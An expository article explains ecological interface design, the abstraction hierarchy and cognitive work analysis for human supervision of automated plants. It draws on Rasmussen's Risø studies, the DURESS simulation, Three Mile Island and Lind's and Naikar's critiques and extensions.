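# Ecological interface design and work domain analysis for supervising automation

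## The problem of supervising a system whose workings cannot be seen

Ecological interface design (EID) is a method for designing displays that show operators the constraints of the system they supervise. A constraint is a limit or relationship that holds whatever the operator does. For example, water that enters a tank either stays in the tank or leaves it. EID is intended to let operators handle events that no designer foresaw. It is based on work domain analysis, which describes the system people act on (the work domain) by its purposes, laws, functions and components, and deliberately leaves out what any particular worker does to it. The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed EID in the late 1980s for nuclear power stations and similar plants. Designers have since tried it in operating theatres, cockpits, command posts and control stations for automated vehicles.

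Most of the time, automatic loops control a large plant, with many running at once. In a boiler, for example, a sensor measures the water level, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. The operators watch, adjust the targets and step in when something fails. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Operators are still needed because, as Rasmussen pointed out in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (1969), automating routine tasks creates a need for supervision and checking.

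In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) listed the reasons why supervising an industrial plant is hard. Plants respond slowly, so operators must act on predictions rather than steer by continuous feedback as a driver does. Subsystems affect one another, so a single fault spreads along several paths. Sensor data are incomplete and uncertain. A wrong action can be catastrophic, so operators cannot learn by trial and error. They also cannot directly see the properties that matter most, such as a power station's thermodynamic cycle. Almost everything they know about the plant's state comes through the control room.

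### Events that nobody planned for

Operators meet three kinds of event. Familiar events, such as a level that drifts and needs a small correction, happen often enough that operators learn to handle them through practice. Unfamiliar but anticipated events, such as the loss of a main cooling pump, are rare, but the designers have prepared a response in advance, as a written procedure or an automatic safety system. Unanticipated events are those that neither the operators nor the designers foresaw. They can result from two ordinary faults at the same time, or from one ordinary fault while a maintenance job has left a valve in an unusual position.

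A procedure records the steps a designer has worked out for a situation and the signs that call for them. Nobody has done that reasoning for an unanticipated event, so the operator may find no procedure that fits or, worse, one that nearly fits. Displays built around tasks have the same gap, though it is less obvious. The designer lists the tasks, works out which variables each requires, and puts those on the screen. A variable that no listed task requires ends up on a secondary page or is left out. Yet Rasmussen found that parameters of no concern in normal operation can become vital when the plant is in an abnormal state.

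Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, a short history of Rasmussen's early work, gives two reasons why designers cannot solve the problem just by foreseeing more faults. Rare faults combine in more ways than a designer can go through, and extra equipment for every very rare fault may cost too much. As designers get better at automating the cases they can foresee, more of the operator's work consists of cases the designers could not foresee. Regulators still worry about such cases. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* was meant to provide a basis for deciding whether the nuclear industry's procedures and training need further development.

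### One sensor, one indicator

The conventional control room gives each measured variable its own indicator, an arrangement engineers call the single-sensor-single-indicator display.

Vicente and Rasmussen consider the most serious drawback to be that information the operator needs may be missing altogether. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, but the operator often wants to know something that no sensor measures, such as whether as much mass is leaving a vessel as entering it. A knowledgeable operator can in principle work this out from the separate readings during normal operation, with some effort, but generally not during a fault. Even when all the necessary data are on the panel, the operator still has to find them among rows of similar-looking meters whose arrangement shows little about how the readings are related.

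Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that work like a polar planimeter, which measures the area of any flat figure directly, rather than like a ruler. A ruler measures only length, so anyone who uses one to find the area of a triangle must know the formula and do the arithmetic. They took the comparison from the psychologist Sverker Runeson, who called devices like the ruler rote instruments and devices like the planimeter smart ones.

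They also offered a thought experiment in which you tie your shoes through a conventional control room. You cannot touch or see the laces, so you type commands to two robot arms and read 15 meters, which give the x, y and z coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. A task that children manage becomes close to impossible, even before anything goes wrong. If a lace snapped on a real shoe, you would see it, but on the panel you have to infer it from a few needles at odd values.

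Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that the shoelace example exaggerates and that a power plant would be difficult to run with any display. They claimed only that the display should not add to the difficulty. The example is also a little unfair, since it removes direct action as well as direct sight and so does not isolate the effect of the meters. But it shows fairly well what information is missing. One position per lace does not determine the lace's shape, which a person tying a knot needs to know.

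The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made control room displays a public concern. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The panel had a lamp for the valve, but it showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position, and for more than two hours the operators believed the valve was shut. Coolant temperature and pressure were displayed on separate instruments, and operators could tell from them that the water was boiling only by comparing both readings with the properties of steam. A high water-level reading elsewhere in the system also misled the operators. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission investigated, and by 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued guidelines for control rooms.

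Replacing the meters with screens does not solve the problem by itself, because a screen can also show one indicator per sensor. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), an analysis of events in computerised control rooms, lists unclear status indicators, counterintuitive displays of valve direction and hard-to-interpret graphics among the contributors to operators' deviations.

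### From instruments to operators at Risø

Rasmussen had worked on the problem for well over a decade before Three Mile Island. He belonged to the electronics group at Risø National Laboratory, which Denmark had set up to research peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the group's early work was on the reliability of reactor instruments. In Kant's account, Rasmussen came to think that nobody could assess a plant's reliability without including the operator, who was the only component flexible enough to deal with a rare fault and also the hardest to predict. A report from the group called the human element "the imp of the system".

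Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965 to find out where operators got into trouble. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants for radioactive or fissile material, and five during the handling of radioactive material in shielded rooms. Most began during unusual work, such as first operation, an experiment or maintenance. Only about five began during routine operation, all because of technical failures. Human action set off roughly three quarters of the 29, but simple slips seem to have been essential in only three. He judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

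This sample is small and selected, and Rasmussen said that he could draw only very general conclusions from it, by subjective judgement. Designers guard against the slips they can foresee, so those slips rarely grow into accidents, and the reports mostly describe what designers did not foresee. Rasmussen saw this, and it supports his point about the limits of foresight. But accident reports don't show how often operators meet an unforeseen condition and recover from it. The same limit applies to his finding that in about a third of the cases someone had not followed a prescribed procedure. He attributed this to operators "improving" procedures that were written for rare dangers and are inefficient on ordinary days. Quite possibly operators also do this on many days when nothing goes wrong, which accident reports don't cover.

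Operators in the reactor accidents also tended to distrust display readings that pointed to a rare but dangerous state. Rasmussen compared them with the French astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky in 1795 when he saw Neptune and took it for a star. When he found that it had moved between two observations, which a star would not do, he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. He was following a routine for recording positions, so it was reasonable to conclude that he had made an error. An operator who has seen dozens of faulty gauges and never a serious leak has similar reason to blame the gauge.

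The group next studied how people look for faults. Plant malfunctions are too rare to supply many recordings, so the group tape-recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they repaired oscilloscopes, television sets and other instruments. Rasmussen drew tentative conclusions from thirty cases in 1969. He and Jensen published a detailed analysis of forty protocols in 1974, and Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, compared the results with recordings of operators starting up power stations.

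The technicians seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked. Sometimes thinking about the picture on a faulty instrument's screen would have led them almost to the broken part, but they used it only to decide which subsystem to open, even when they had remarked on its telling features aloud. They then made a rapid series of simple checks, such as replacing the vacuum tubes or measuring a voltage and comparing it with the normal value. They did this even in cases that the experimenters had designed to have an obvious short cut. Only when taking readings was unpleasant or risky did they think carefully about the information they already had.

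The technicians' method was reasonable, since a dozen easy checks may well take less effort than one hard inference, and it found the fault in most cases. Problems arise when people use an efficient habit in a situation it does not fit. It is less certain how far the finding applies to a control room. A technician's goal is to repair an instrument, not to keep a dangerous process within bounds, and Rasmussen himself warned about the difference. The power station recordings offer partial support. The operators rarely read out a number. They talked about the state of the plant and the next job, and Rasmussen inferred that they relied on a "process feel" that they could not put into words. He noted that they even took cues from the clicking of relays.

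These findings place conflicting demands on display designers. Rasmussen cautioned engineers, who tend to reason from physics, against designing displays to suit their own way of thinking, because the people who use the displays mostly work by routine. But when an unanticipated event occurs, somebody has to reason from physics. Rasmussen's early proposal was to offer several kinds of picture: easily recognised patterns for monitoring, flow diagrams for choosing a countermeasure, and textbook-style graphs, showing the normal relation between the variables, for identifying what had gone wrong. These graphs are a recognisable forerunner of the ecological display. He also wanted the primary measurements to stay in view so that operators could judge whether an instrument had failed, which matters when a display depends on calculated quantities.

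The group planned to try such displays at Risø's research reactor DR-2, and to test them only after the operators had used them long enough to form habits. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) lists experience with a prototype digital console at a research reactor among the department's influential studies, along with the two field studies and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. The later *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) went beyond dangerous plants and also drew on studies of libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy (2) behind and beyond, a "constructivist turn"* (Le Coze, 2015) sees cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, as the common origin of all this work.

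Rasmussen and Vicente (1988) introduced ecological interface design in print in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*. They started from Rasmussen's distinction between practised skill, stored rules and reasoning from knowledge, and proposed that a display should support all three without forcing people to think harder than the task demands. This fits what the technicians did, since people who avoid hard reasoning whenever they can will do better if the display shows them what they would otherwise have to work out.

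*Coping with human errors through system design* (Rasmussen and Vicente, 1989) extended the argument to mistakes. Many errors come from the same adaptation that makes people skilled, so neither training nor a perfect interface will remove them. The designer should therefore aim to help operators recover. *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy. A strong program for a hard problem* (Le Coze, 2015) highlights the related idea that an error is an "unsuccessful experiment with unacceptable consequences".

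The 1990 paper with the shoelace example explained how the method drew on James Gibson's ecological psychology, which gave it its name, and worked through a design for a small thermal-hydraulic system. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, then presented the theoretical foundations. The method requires a description of the plant that does not start from a list of expected events. For this description, Vicente and Rasmussen used Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical form.

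## How the abstraction hierarchy describes a system

During a disturbance, the operator of a large plant may face thousands of instruments and hundreds of alarms. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, argued that this complexity belongs to the description of the plant rather than to the plant itself, just as a simple object becomes complex under a microscope. A control room with one indicator per sensor offers only one level of detail, so it must always show the finest detail that any situation might require. Rasmussen and Lind wanted computers to turn the same measurements into several descriptions, so that the operator could choose the one that suited the problem.

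The abstraction hierarchy consists of five such descriptions. At the top, functional purpose covers what the system is for and the limits it must respect. A power station, for instance, must produce electricity and do so safely. Abstract function covers the flows and stores of mass, energy or information by which the system achieves its purpose, and the laws that govern them. Generalized function covers standard processes such as heating, cooling and storage, without reference to the equipment that performs them. Physical function covers what each piece of equipment, such as a pump, valve or heater, does and can do. Physical form covers how the equipment looks, what it is made of and where it stands.

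### Means, ends and parts

Means-ends links connect adjacent levels of the hierarchy. An item's links to the level above show why it is there, and its links to the level below show how it is achieved. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrated this with everyday actions. People move from place to place by walking, swimming or climbing (how), and they may do it to find privacy or to join someone on the far side of a pool (why). The labels depend on the starting item, so if that item is finding privacy, moving from place to place becomes the "how".

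The links also branch in both directions. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a guide that grew out of Australian defence projects, uses the example of a home. A stove, an oven and a microwave can each produce a meal, while a single telephone line serves both calls and the internet. When one means serves two ends, using it for one may interfere with the other.

The means in an abstraction hierarchy are things and processes, not actions. In an example that Naikar and colleagues adapted from Vicente, a furnace and a fireplace are means of keeping warm, whereas going down to the basement and lighting the fire are actions. A flow chart lists such actions in a fixed order, so it fits only the events its author had in mind. If people forget their house keys, a chart of how they usually come in won't help them, but they can still find a way in from a plan of the walls, doors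 and windows.

All five levels of the abstraction hierarchy describe the same system at the same moment. They are not a chain of command, though they can look like one because the purposes are at the top. The upper levels provide the standard for judging the lower ones. For example, an operator has to know what a valve is for to tell whether its setting is right.

A parts list divides a plant into subsystems, then components, down to nuts and bolts. Each step adds detail but keeps the same type of description. Analysts treat this part-whole division as a separate dimension and usually draw it across the page, with the five levels of abstraction down the side. In the home example, the columns are the whole house, its rooms and the contents of the rooms, so cooking appears under the kitchen and rinsing under the dishwasher. Moving up a level of abstraction changes the concepts and, as Rasmussen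 and Lind stressed, adds information about how the functions below work together. For example, even a complete list of pumps and pipes omits the rule that inflow must match outflow to keep the amount in a tank constant.

In practice, people mostly think about the purposes of the whole plant and the physical details of single components, so their reasoning runs roughly along the diagonal of the grid.

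### DURESS, level by level

Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated the method on DURESS, a simulated plant that is small enough to describe completely but has some of the difficulties of a real one. Two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves, supply two reservoirs, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator uses these controls to keep the water in one reservoir at 40 °C and in the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet an externally set demand. Every control takes effect with a delay, and the operator can damage a reservoir by heating it while it is empty or by letting it overflow.

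| Level | What it contains for DURESS |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water at 40 °C in one reservoir and 20 °C in the other; enough water in each to meet demand; no spilling, boiling or damage |
| Abstract function | For each reservoir, a mass balance (source, inventory, sink) and an energy balance (two sources, inventory, sink) |
| Generalized function | Supplying heat; supplying water, which also cools; storing water and heat; removing water and heat |
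| Physical function | The valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs, with their settings |
| Physical form | The appearance and layout of the same components |

The operator's goals are at the top of the table, but the controls are all at the level of physical function. An ordinary diagram of the pipes and valves, with the target temperatures marked on it, covers the purposes and the two physical levels. The operator has to supply the two levels in between.

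For DURESS, abstract function amounts to a few equations. The mass balance of a reservoir is

dV/dt = (I − O) / ρ

where V is the volume of water, I and O are the masses flowing in and out each second, and ρ is the density of water. If more water enters than leaves, the volume rises. The energy balance has a similar form, with two sources of energy, the heater and the incoming water. The temperature T depends on both balances:

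T = E / (ρcV)

where E is the stored energy and c is the specific heat capacity of water, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Sensors can measure flows and levels directly, but a computer has to calculate the energy.

### How one adjustment disturbs another

The operator's two goals conflict because temperature depends on energy per unit of mass, and no redesign can change that. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 litres at 40 °C and the operator adds 20 litres at 10 °C to prepare for a rise in demand. The stored energy rises, because even cold water carries some heat, but the temperature falls to 35 °C. The effect runs only one way, because turning up the heater raises the temperature without changing the amount of water.

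It does suggest an order of work. An operator who settles the volume before the temperature avoids having to go back and readjust the heater. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an experiment by Moray and colleagues on a similar system, in which most participants had found this strategy after 12 trials.

Another coupling comes from the equipment. Each feedwater stream carries both mass and energy, so opening a valve changes both balances. Vicente and Rasmussen attributed this to the designer's choices and wrote that separate components for mass and energy would remove it. That seems slightly too strong, because any water that enters a reservoir brings heat with it. A designer could perhaps make the effect harmless, for example by feeding in water already at the right temperature.

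The two reservoirs also affect each other, because either stream can feed either reservoir. An operator who adjusts a valve to give one reservoir more water may leave the other with less. A designer could prevent this by giving each reservoir its own stream, but the operator would then have no spare route when a stream fails.

### Tracing causes upward and reasons downward

Suppose a reservoir springs a leak. At the physical levels, the tank has a hole. At the level of generalized function, the reservoir no longer stores all the water it receives. At the level of abstract function, it loses mass and energy faster than the known outflow accounts for. At the top level, it will soon fail to meet demand. The temperature need not change at first, because the leaking water carries away energy in proportion to its mass. The obvious remedy is to add feedwater, but that cools the reservoir and puts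 the temperature goal at risk too.

The reasons for a component run in the opposite direction. One reservoir has to stay at 40 °C, so it needs energy, which requires a source of heat, which the heater provides. An operator who knows this can work out what the plant loses when the heater fails and what might replace it. In DURESS, the operator can do little except let in less cold water.

Rasmussen and Lind recommended that operators begin at the top during a disturbance, first judging the consequences for production and safety, then looking for alternative resources, and only after that searching for the basic cause. The links also help operators trace a missed goal to a single component. If the temperature of a reservoir drifts, for example, the operator can check whether the volume has changed. If it has, the operator can look at the mass balance. If it has not, something is wrong with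 the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the error is in the energy coming in or going out and, if it is coming in, whether the heater or the feedwater is responsible.

Suppose something blocks a valve in one of the streams. At the level of physical function, the valve is set to open, but at the level of generalized function, the flow is zero, and the mismatch reveals the blockage. Even without a procedure for that particular valve, the operator can then go up from the blocked stream to the function it served, supplying water, and come down by a different link to the other stream. If that stream has the capacity, it can feed both reservoirs.

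### Whether the hierarchy covers unforeseen faults

The blocked stream is a fairly easy case, since the plant already contains a spare. Vicente and Rasmussen claimed more broadly that a display based on the hierarchy should let operators control the plant whatever the abnormality. They argued that the laws of conservation hold no matter what has gone wrong, and that the original design limits the means anyone can use in response. A hierarchy that contains both the laws and the means should therefore apply even to a fault that nobody has imagined.

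A leak upsets the mass balance equation above without violating the conservation of mass, because the equation counts only the known inflow and outflow. The volume therefore falls faster than the equation predicts. This discrepancy can reveal that water is escaping through a crack, a failed seal or an open drain, but it does not show which, and a faulty flow meter could produce the same discrepancy.

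The argument from the means is weaker. Vicente and Rasmussen described the hierarchy as an inventory of all the available means, related to all the relevant ends. The equipment may be finite, but its possible uses are much harder to list. Naikar and colleagues mentioned a pump in a nuclear plant that circulates fluid during production and can heat it during start-up. They also noted that people could drink the water from a dishwasher if they had to. An analyst who records only that the pump circulates fluid has left out a physically available means of heating it.

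Vicente and Rasmussen conceded a related limit. A fault may change the plant's structure, so that a property the designer saw no reason to display becomes important. In their example of a panel for tying shoes, if a lace broke, its tension would help the operator diagnose the fault, but the designer had left tension out as irrelevant. With an ecological display, they wrote, "You have to trust the designer". They suggested that research on self-organisation might offer ideas, but proposed no remedy.

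This concession is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that designers should evaluate the content of an ecological display by analysis and use experiments only to decide its form. If an omitted property can turn out to matter, experience with real faults is evidence about the content too.

*Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) describes a computer program that combined a model of a thermal-hydraulic process, organised by the hierarchy, with a simple reasoning mechanism that contained no knowledge of the plant. Given rough information about the plant's state, the program produced lines of reasoning for several types of event, including difficult faults. So for a small process, at least, the hierarchy can hold enough information to reason about faults without a separate rule for each. However, the evidence comes from worked examples. The program also follows every link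 reliably, so it is a poor guide to what an operator under pressure will do.

Naikar and colleagues also cited studies in which researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and mapped their remarks onto the grid of levels and parts. The grid could accommodate all the routes people took. This supports the hierarchy only weakly, because almost any remark about a plant would fit on a grid that runs from purposes to physical objects. Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, found that no experiment had yet compared a display based on the hierarchy with another type of display, and used DURESS to make that comparison.

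### Lind's criticism and his alternative

Morten Lind, Rasmussen's co-author in 1981, later criticized the hierarchy. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he used power plant examples to argue that the meanings of the levels and of the relations between them are vague. He wanted more precise distinctions, no fixed number of levels, and more attention to how an analyst identifies the levels. He also warned that any attempt to clarify the hierarchy would reduce the range of work domains it could describe.

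The abstraction hierarchy for DURESS uses the same type of link for three different relationships. The temperature goal depends on mass and energy because of what temperature is. The heater supplies heat because someone built it to do so. A valve's physical form and its physical function are two descriptions of the same object.

Analysts have also filled in the levels differently. Naikar and colleagues found that some put safety at the top level and others at the second. At the fourth level, some named the equipment instead of describing what it can do.

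Lind's alternative is multilevel flow modelling, a language for describing industrial processes by their goals and functions. Lind (2011) explained it with a water mill in *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling*. The modeller represents each flow of mass or energy as a structure built from a small set of standard functions, including source, transport, storage, balance and sink.

The mill has three such structures. In the first, water runs from the river to the wheel and away again. In the second, the energy of the water turns the wheel and the millstone. In the third, grain passes between the stones and comes out as flour and shells. The water is a means of providing the energy, and the energy is a means of moving and grinding the grain, with the goal of delivering flour to the miller. When Lind added a lubrication system, he used a different type of relation to connect it, because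 oil enables the machinery to turn but doesn't drive it. The number of levels therefore depends on the plant, and each link has a defined type.

This strictness lets a program trace causes and consequences through a plant's model, once an engineer has built it, without new rules for that plant. For example, more flow into a store raises its contents in any plant. If the miller opens the sluice gate, the model implies that more water collects in the channel above the wheel, which may increase the flow onto the wheel.

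The drawback is that the language suits industrial processes with flows of material, energy and information, the kind of narrowing Lind had predicted. The language also leaves much to the modeller's judgement. Lind (2017) acknowledged that the process of building a model was less developed than the language.

Rasmussen and Vicente disagreed about the number of levels before Lind's criticism appeared. According to Naikar and colleagues, Rasmussen once thought the five levels might be an artefact of thermodynamic systems but later became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient. Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five levels to be relevant to every work system.

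Naikar and colleagues cited Lind and partly answered him. They agreed that analysts had no explicit process for finding the right number of levels, so they outlined one. The analyst collects the things workers refer to, asks how and why about each, groups the answers into categories and then arranges the categories by means and ends. They also defined each level at length and adopted Rasmussen's newer names for the levels, such as "values and priority measures" for abstract function, which better suit domains without physical laws. These names were meant to keep the breadth that Lind was prepared to give up for precision.

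They then loosened their own definitions by advising analysts to put safety at the fourth level if workers in the domain reason about it there. That would make the description depend partly on how workers think, which is awkward for a method that is supposed to describe the work domain independently of them.

The vagueness would matter most if analysts working separately produced very different models. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared independently developed models of two military-style command and control environments and found similarities in their content and types of item. This is somewhat reassuring, although analysts can agree on what to include in a model without agreeing on what its links mean.

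## Cognitive work analysis and its five phases

The abstraction hierarchy is designed to leave out who works on a system and what they do to it. Designers need to know both to decide which jobs to automate, how to divide the rest and how to train people for them. Cognitive work analysis is a framework that covers these questions in five phases. The first is work domain analysis, and the other four add constraints from the tasks, the possible ways of doing them, the division of labour and human abilities. Rasmussen's group at Risø developed most of the concepts in the 1960s and 1970s, and Vicente set them out as five phases in a 1999 textbook.

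### Directions and maps

Vicente's book uses Rasmussen's distinction between normative, descriptive and formative analysis. A normative analysis specifies how people should do a job, usually as a sequence of tasks. A descriptive analysis records how they do it now. A formative analysis identifies the constraints on how they could do it, which allows for ways that nobody has tried.

Route directions are normative. "Left at the church, then third right" is quick to follow and requires no knowledge of the town, but it works from only one starting point and is useless if a road on the route is closed. A map takes more effort to read, but it lets drivers choose their own route and still helps them when they are lost. A record of the routes that local drivers take would be descriptive. It might include clever short cuts, but it could not include routes over a bridge that has not been built yet.

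Prescribed tasks break down because real conditions rarely match the planned ones exactly. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, cite a field study of a large fire department. One of its procedures forbids teams to approach a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire into the other. But a firefighter described an incident in which crews used opposing hoses as their main tactic. The department accepted such departures if they served its goals and were unlikely to hurt anyone.

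Describing current practice avoids that mistake but ties the new design to the old tools. Suppose operators keep a handwritten log because their screens show no trends. A faithful description would include log-keeping as a task, and the designer might computerise the log instead of displaying the trends. Observers also see mostly familiar events, and they can't observe systems that don't exist yet, such as the unbuilt aircraft that some defence researchers advise on. Elix and Naikar (2008) pointed out that an analyst can study constraints without a working system.

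The three types of analysis overlap in practice. Analysts learn about constraints largely from manuals, interviews and observation, so a formative analysis draws on normative and descriptive material. Vicente also considered some form of task analysis indispensable, and instructions are more useful than a description of the work domain when the task is known and time is short. Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, found that task analysis and work domain analysis each identified requirements that the other had missed.

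### One plant through the phases

| Phase | Question | Main tool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What are people acting on, and what is it for? | Abstraction hierarchy | The purposes, laws, functions and equipment that bear on any action |
| Control task analysis | What needs doing, whoever does it and however they do it? | Decision ladder | The information and decisions that recurring situations require |
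| Strategies analysis | In what ways can people do it? | Information flow map | The possible methods and the demands of each |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who can do what? | The earlier tools, marked to show who does each part | The possible divisions of work among people and machines |
| Worker competencies analysis | What must the workers be able to do? | Skills, rules and knowledge | Requirements for training and for the form of displays |

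An example plant has one tank, a pump that can supply 0.5 litres of water a second at 10 °C, a 25 kW heater and an outlet valve. The tank is empty at start-up. The operator has to bring it to 100 litres at 40 °C and then deliver 0.2 litres a second at that temperature.

The work domain analysis looks much like the one for DURESS. It includes the rule that the heater must not run dry, and an energy balance. Warming 0.2 litres of water a second by 30 °C takes about 25 kW, so the heater can only just keep up with demand. No procedure can get more hot water out of the plant for long.

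### The decision ladder

Control task analysis covers the start-up itself. Its tool is the decision ladder, a diagram shaped like a stepladder, in which boxes stand for mental activities and ovals for the resulting knowledge. Going up the left leg, the person notices that something needs attention, gathers information and identifies the state of the system. At the top, the person predicts the consequences of the options, weighs them against the goals and settles on a target state. Going down the right leg, the person chooses tasks and resources, plans a procedure and carries it out.

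A new operator might go through the whole ladder. Told to start the plant, the operator reads the level and the valve positions, concludes that the tank is empty and the outlet is shut, and considers whether speed matters more than protecting the heater. The operator then sets a target of 100 litres at 40 °C, realizes that water must go in before the heater comes on, works out the order in which to use the controls, and begins.

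When an experienced operator sees an empty tank with a closed outlet and goes straight to the usual routine, this is a shortcut from the left leg of the decision ladder to the right. Rasmussen added such shortcuts to fit his recordings of power station operators. Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, notes that these operators revealed more of their reasoning when a task was unfamiliar. People can also enter the ladder partway up or move through it from right to left. A direct link at the bottom, from alert to execution, represents practised movements that need no deliberation.

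The psychologist Gary Klein independently reached a similar view of expertise. He and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and other experienced decision makers. Very few of the decisions they studied involved comparing options. The decision makers recognised a type of situation and usually knew a typical response, which they might test by imagining how it would go. Naikar shows that this pattern can be represented as a shortcut on the decision ladder.

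Klein's findings make the shortcuts plausible, but they are a weaker test of the ladder as a whole, since a diagram that people can enter anywhere and follow in either direction will fit almost any account of a decision. The ladder is probably more useful as a checklist for designers. The display should let an experienced operator recognise a normal start-up at a glance. It should also show what the operator needs to work through the problem without shortcuts if, say, a maintenance crew has left a drain open and the tank won't fill.

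Naikar and two colleagues later added the contextual activity template, a grid that shows which work functions can occur in which work situations. For the small plant, the situations might be start-up, normal running and shutdown. The operator can supply water in any of them, but heat only while there is water in the tank.

### Several ways to fill a tank

Strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing what the ladder requires. The operator of the small plant has at least three. One is to fill the tank at full speed and then heat it, which takes nearly 12 minutes if no heat escapes, but the operator has only one quantity to watch at a time. Another is to let in 0.2 litres a second, with the heater at full power as soon as water covers it. The water then stays near 40 °C as the tank fills, and the plant is ready in a little over eight minutes, but the operator has to know the right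 ratio of heat to inflow. A third is to adjust by trial and error, which requires no calculation but is slow because the temperature lags behind the controls.

A designer who had only watched operators fill first and then heat might see no reason to display the ratio, and most operators would still be unable to use the faster method. In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, Naikar (2011) wants analysts to include strategies that workers avoid as too laborious, because some are very effective.

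The information flow map shows the steps in each strategy and the information each step needs. Rasmussen's map of one fault-finding strategy begins with a guess about what has failed. The technician applies the guess to a mental model of the working equipment, deduces what the readings should be, and compares them with the actual readings. If they match, the technician accepts the guess. If not, the technician tries another guess or another strategy. Rasmussen's technicians avoided this hard reasoning, and a computer that worked out the expected readings would remove much of the effort.

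The maps describe types of strategy, not exact sequences of actions. Annelise Mark Pejtersen, for example, found five types among library staff and users, including browsing and looking for books similar to a known one. People switch between strategies depending on their time, knowledge and preferences, so a good design should make switching easy.

### Who can do what

In the fourth phase, analysts originally shaded the diagrams from earlier phases to show who did which part. Vicente's example divides the demands of surgery between a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and divides them differently while the patient is waiting for the operation. Naikar and Elix object that this approach describes arrangements in recurring situations, so the fourth phase was not formative. An unforeseen event may require an arrangement that nobody has seen before.

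Their evidence includes a field study of US Navy aircraft carriers. The ships' formal chain of command is rigid, but during complex operations lower-ranking people made critical decisions without their superiors' approval, and the division of work changed with the circumstances.

Naikar and Elix proposed a diagram of work organisation possibilities. The analyst rules out arrangements that could never work and leaves the rest open, rather than listing every arrangement. To decide what to rule out, the analyst uses six criteria that Rasmussen and Vicente had already identified: compliance with regulations, safety and reliability, access to information and controls, coordination, competencies, and workload.

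They applied the criteria to a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. Regulations require the captain to be one of the flying crew, so only the flying crew can take on work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons. One person could pilot the aircraft, but safety requires two. Crew need a window to sight targets by eye, and only four stations have one. With one person at each, 15 combinations of people could share the lookout, and more if extra crew move to the windows after an electrical failure disables the sensors. The crew choose among these possibilities at the time.

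Coordination and workload seldom rule out an arrangement permanently, because people will accept awkward coordination or a heavy load in an emergency. Naikar and Elix treat regulations as firmer limits, but their own evidence weighs slightly against this. The firefighters with opposing hoses broke a standing procedure, and their department considered such improvisation legitimate. An analyst who treats every regulation as permanent could exclude an arrangement that an emergency requires.

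Suppose the small plant has a control room operator, a field operator and an automatic controller. Only the field operator can reach a hand valve on the supply line, and a safety rule requires a person to enable the heater. All three could control the filling or the temperature. But if only the control room has a temperature display, the field operator cannot take over the heating in practice. Naikar and Elix make the general point that displays, teams, training and automation should all support the same set of possible arrangements. In *Designing for Adaptation in Workers' Individual Behaviors and Collective Structures*, Elix and Naikar (2020) describe a case study in which they used the diagram to develop designs.

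Worker competencies analysis completes the example. Holding the level steady with small valve movements is a practised skill. Switching on the heater once water covers it follows a stored rule. Working out why the tank is not warming requires reasoning from the energy balance. If the controller normally does the first two jobs, the operators still need training for the third, and they will get little practice at it.

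### How far analysts agree

All five phases depend on the analyst's judgement, and there is little evidence on how much the results vary between analysts. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compares separately built work domain models of two similar naval combat vessels and reports similarities in scope and content. In their comparison of command and control models, Burns and colleagues traced some of the differences to scope and level of detail. The deeper differences were in how the analysts treated sensors, how far they integrated their models and how they represented some abstract constraints.

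Such choices can affect the display. An analyst who includes the sensors in the model is more likely to give operators a way to check a doubtful reading. Neither comparison measures reliability directly, because the analysts modelled different systems, which may explain some of the differences. A better test would have several analysts model the same system.

Cornelissen and McClure, in *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, tested a method for the third phase on novice analysts. Individual novices achieved only average reliability and validity, but pooling their results into a group model improved both. The study recommends that analysts work alone first and then combine their models, which is sensible but takes more work. The study measured reliability by having analysts repeat the analysis, so it tested each analyst's consistency but not agreement between analysts. Validity is also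 hard to score for a formative method, because a strategy missing from the reference list may still be possible.

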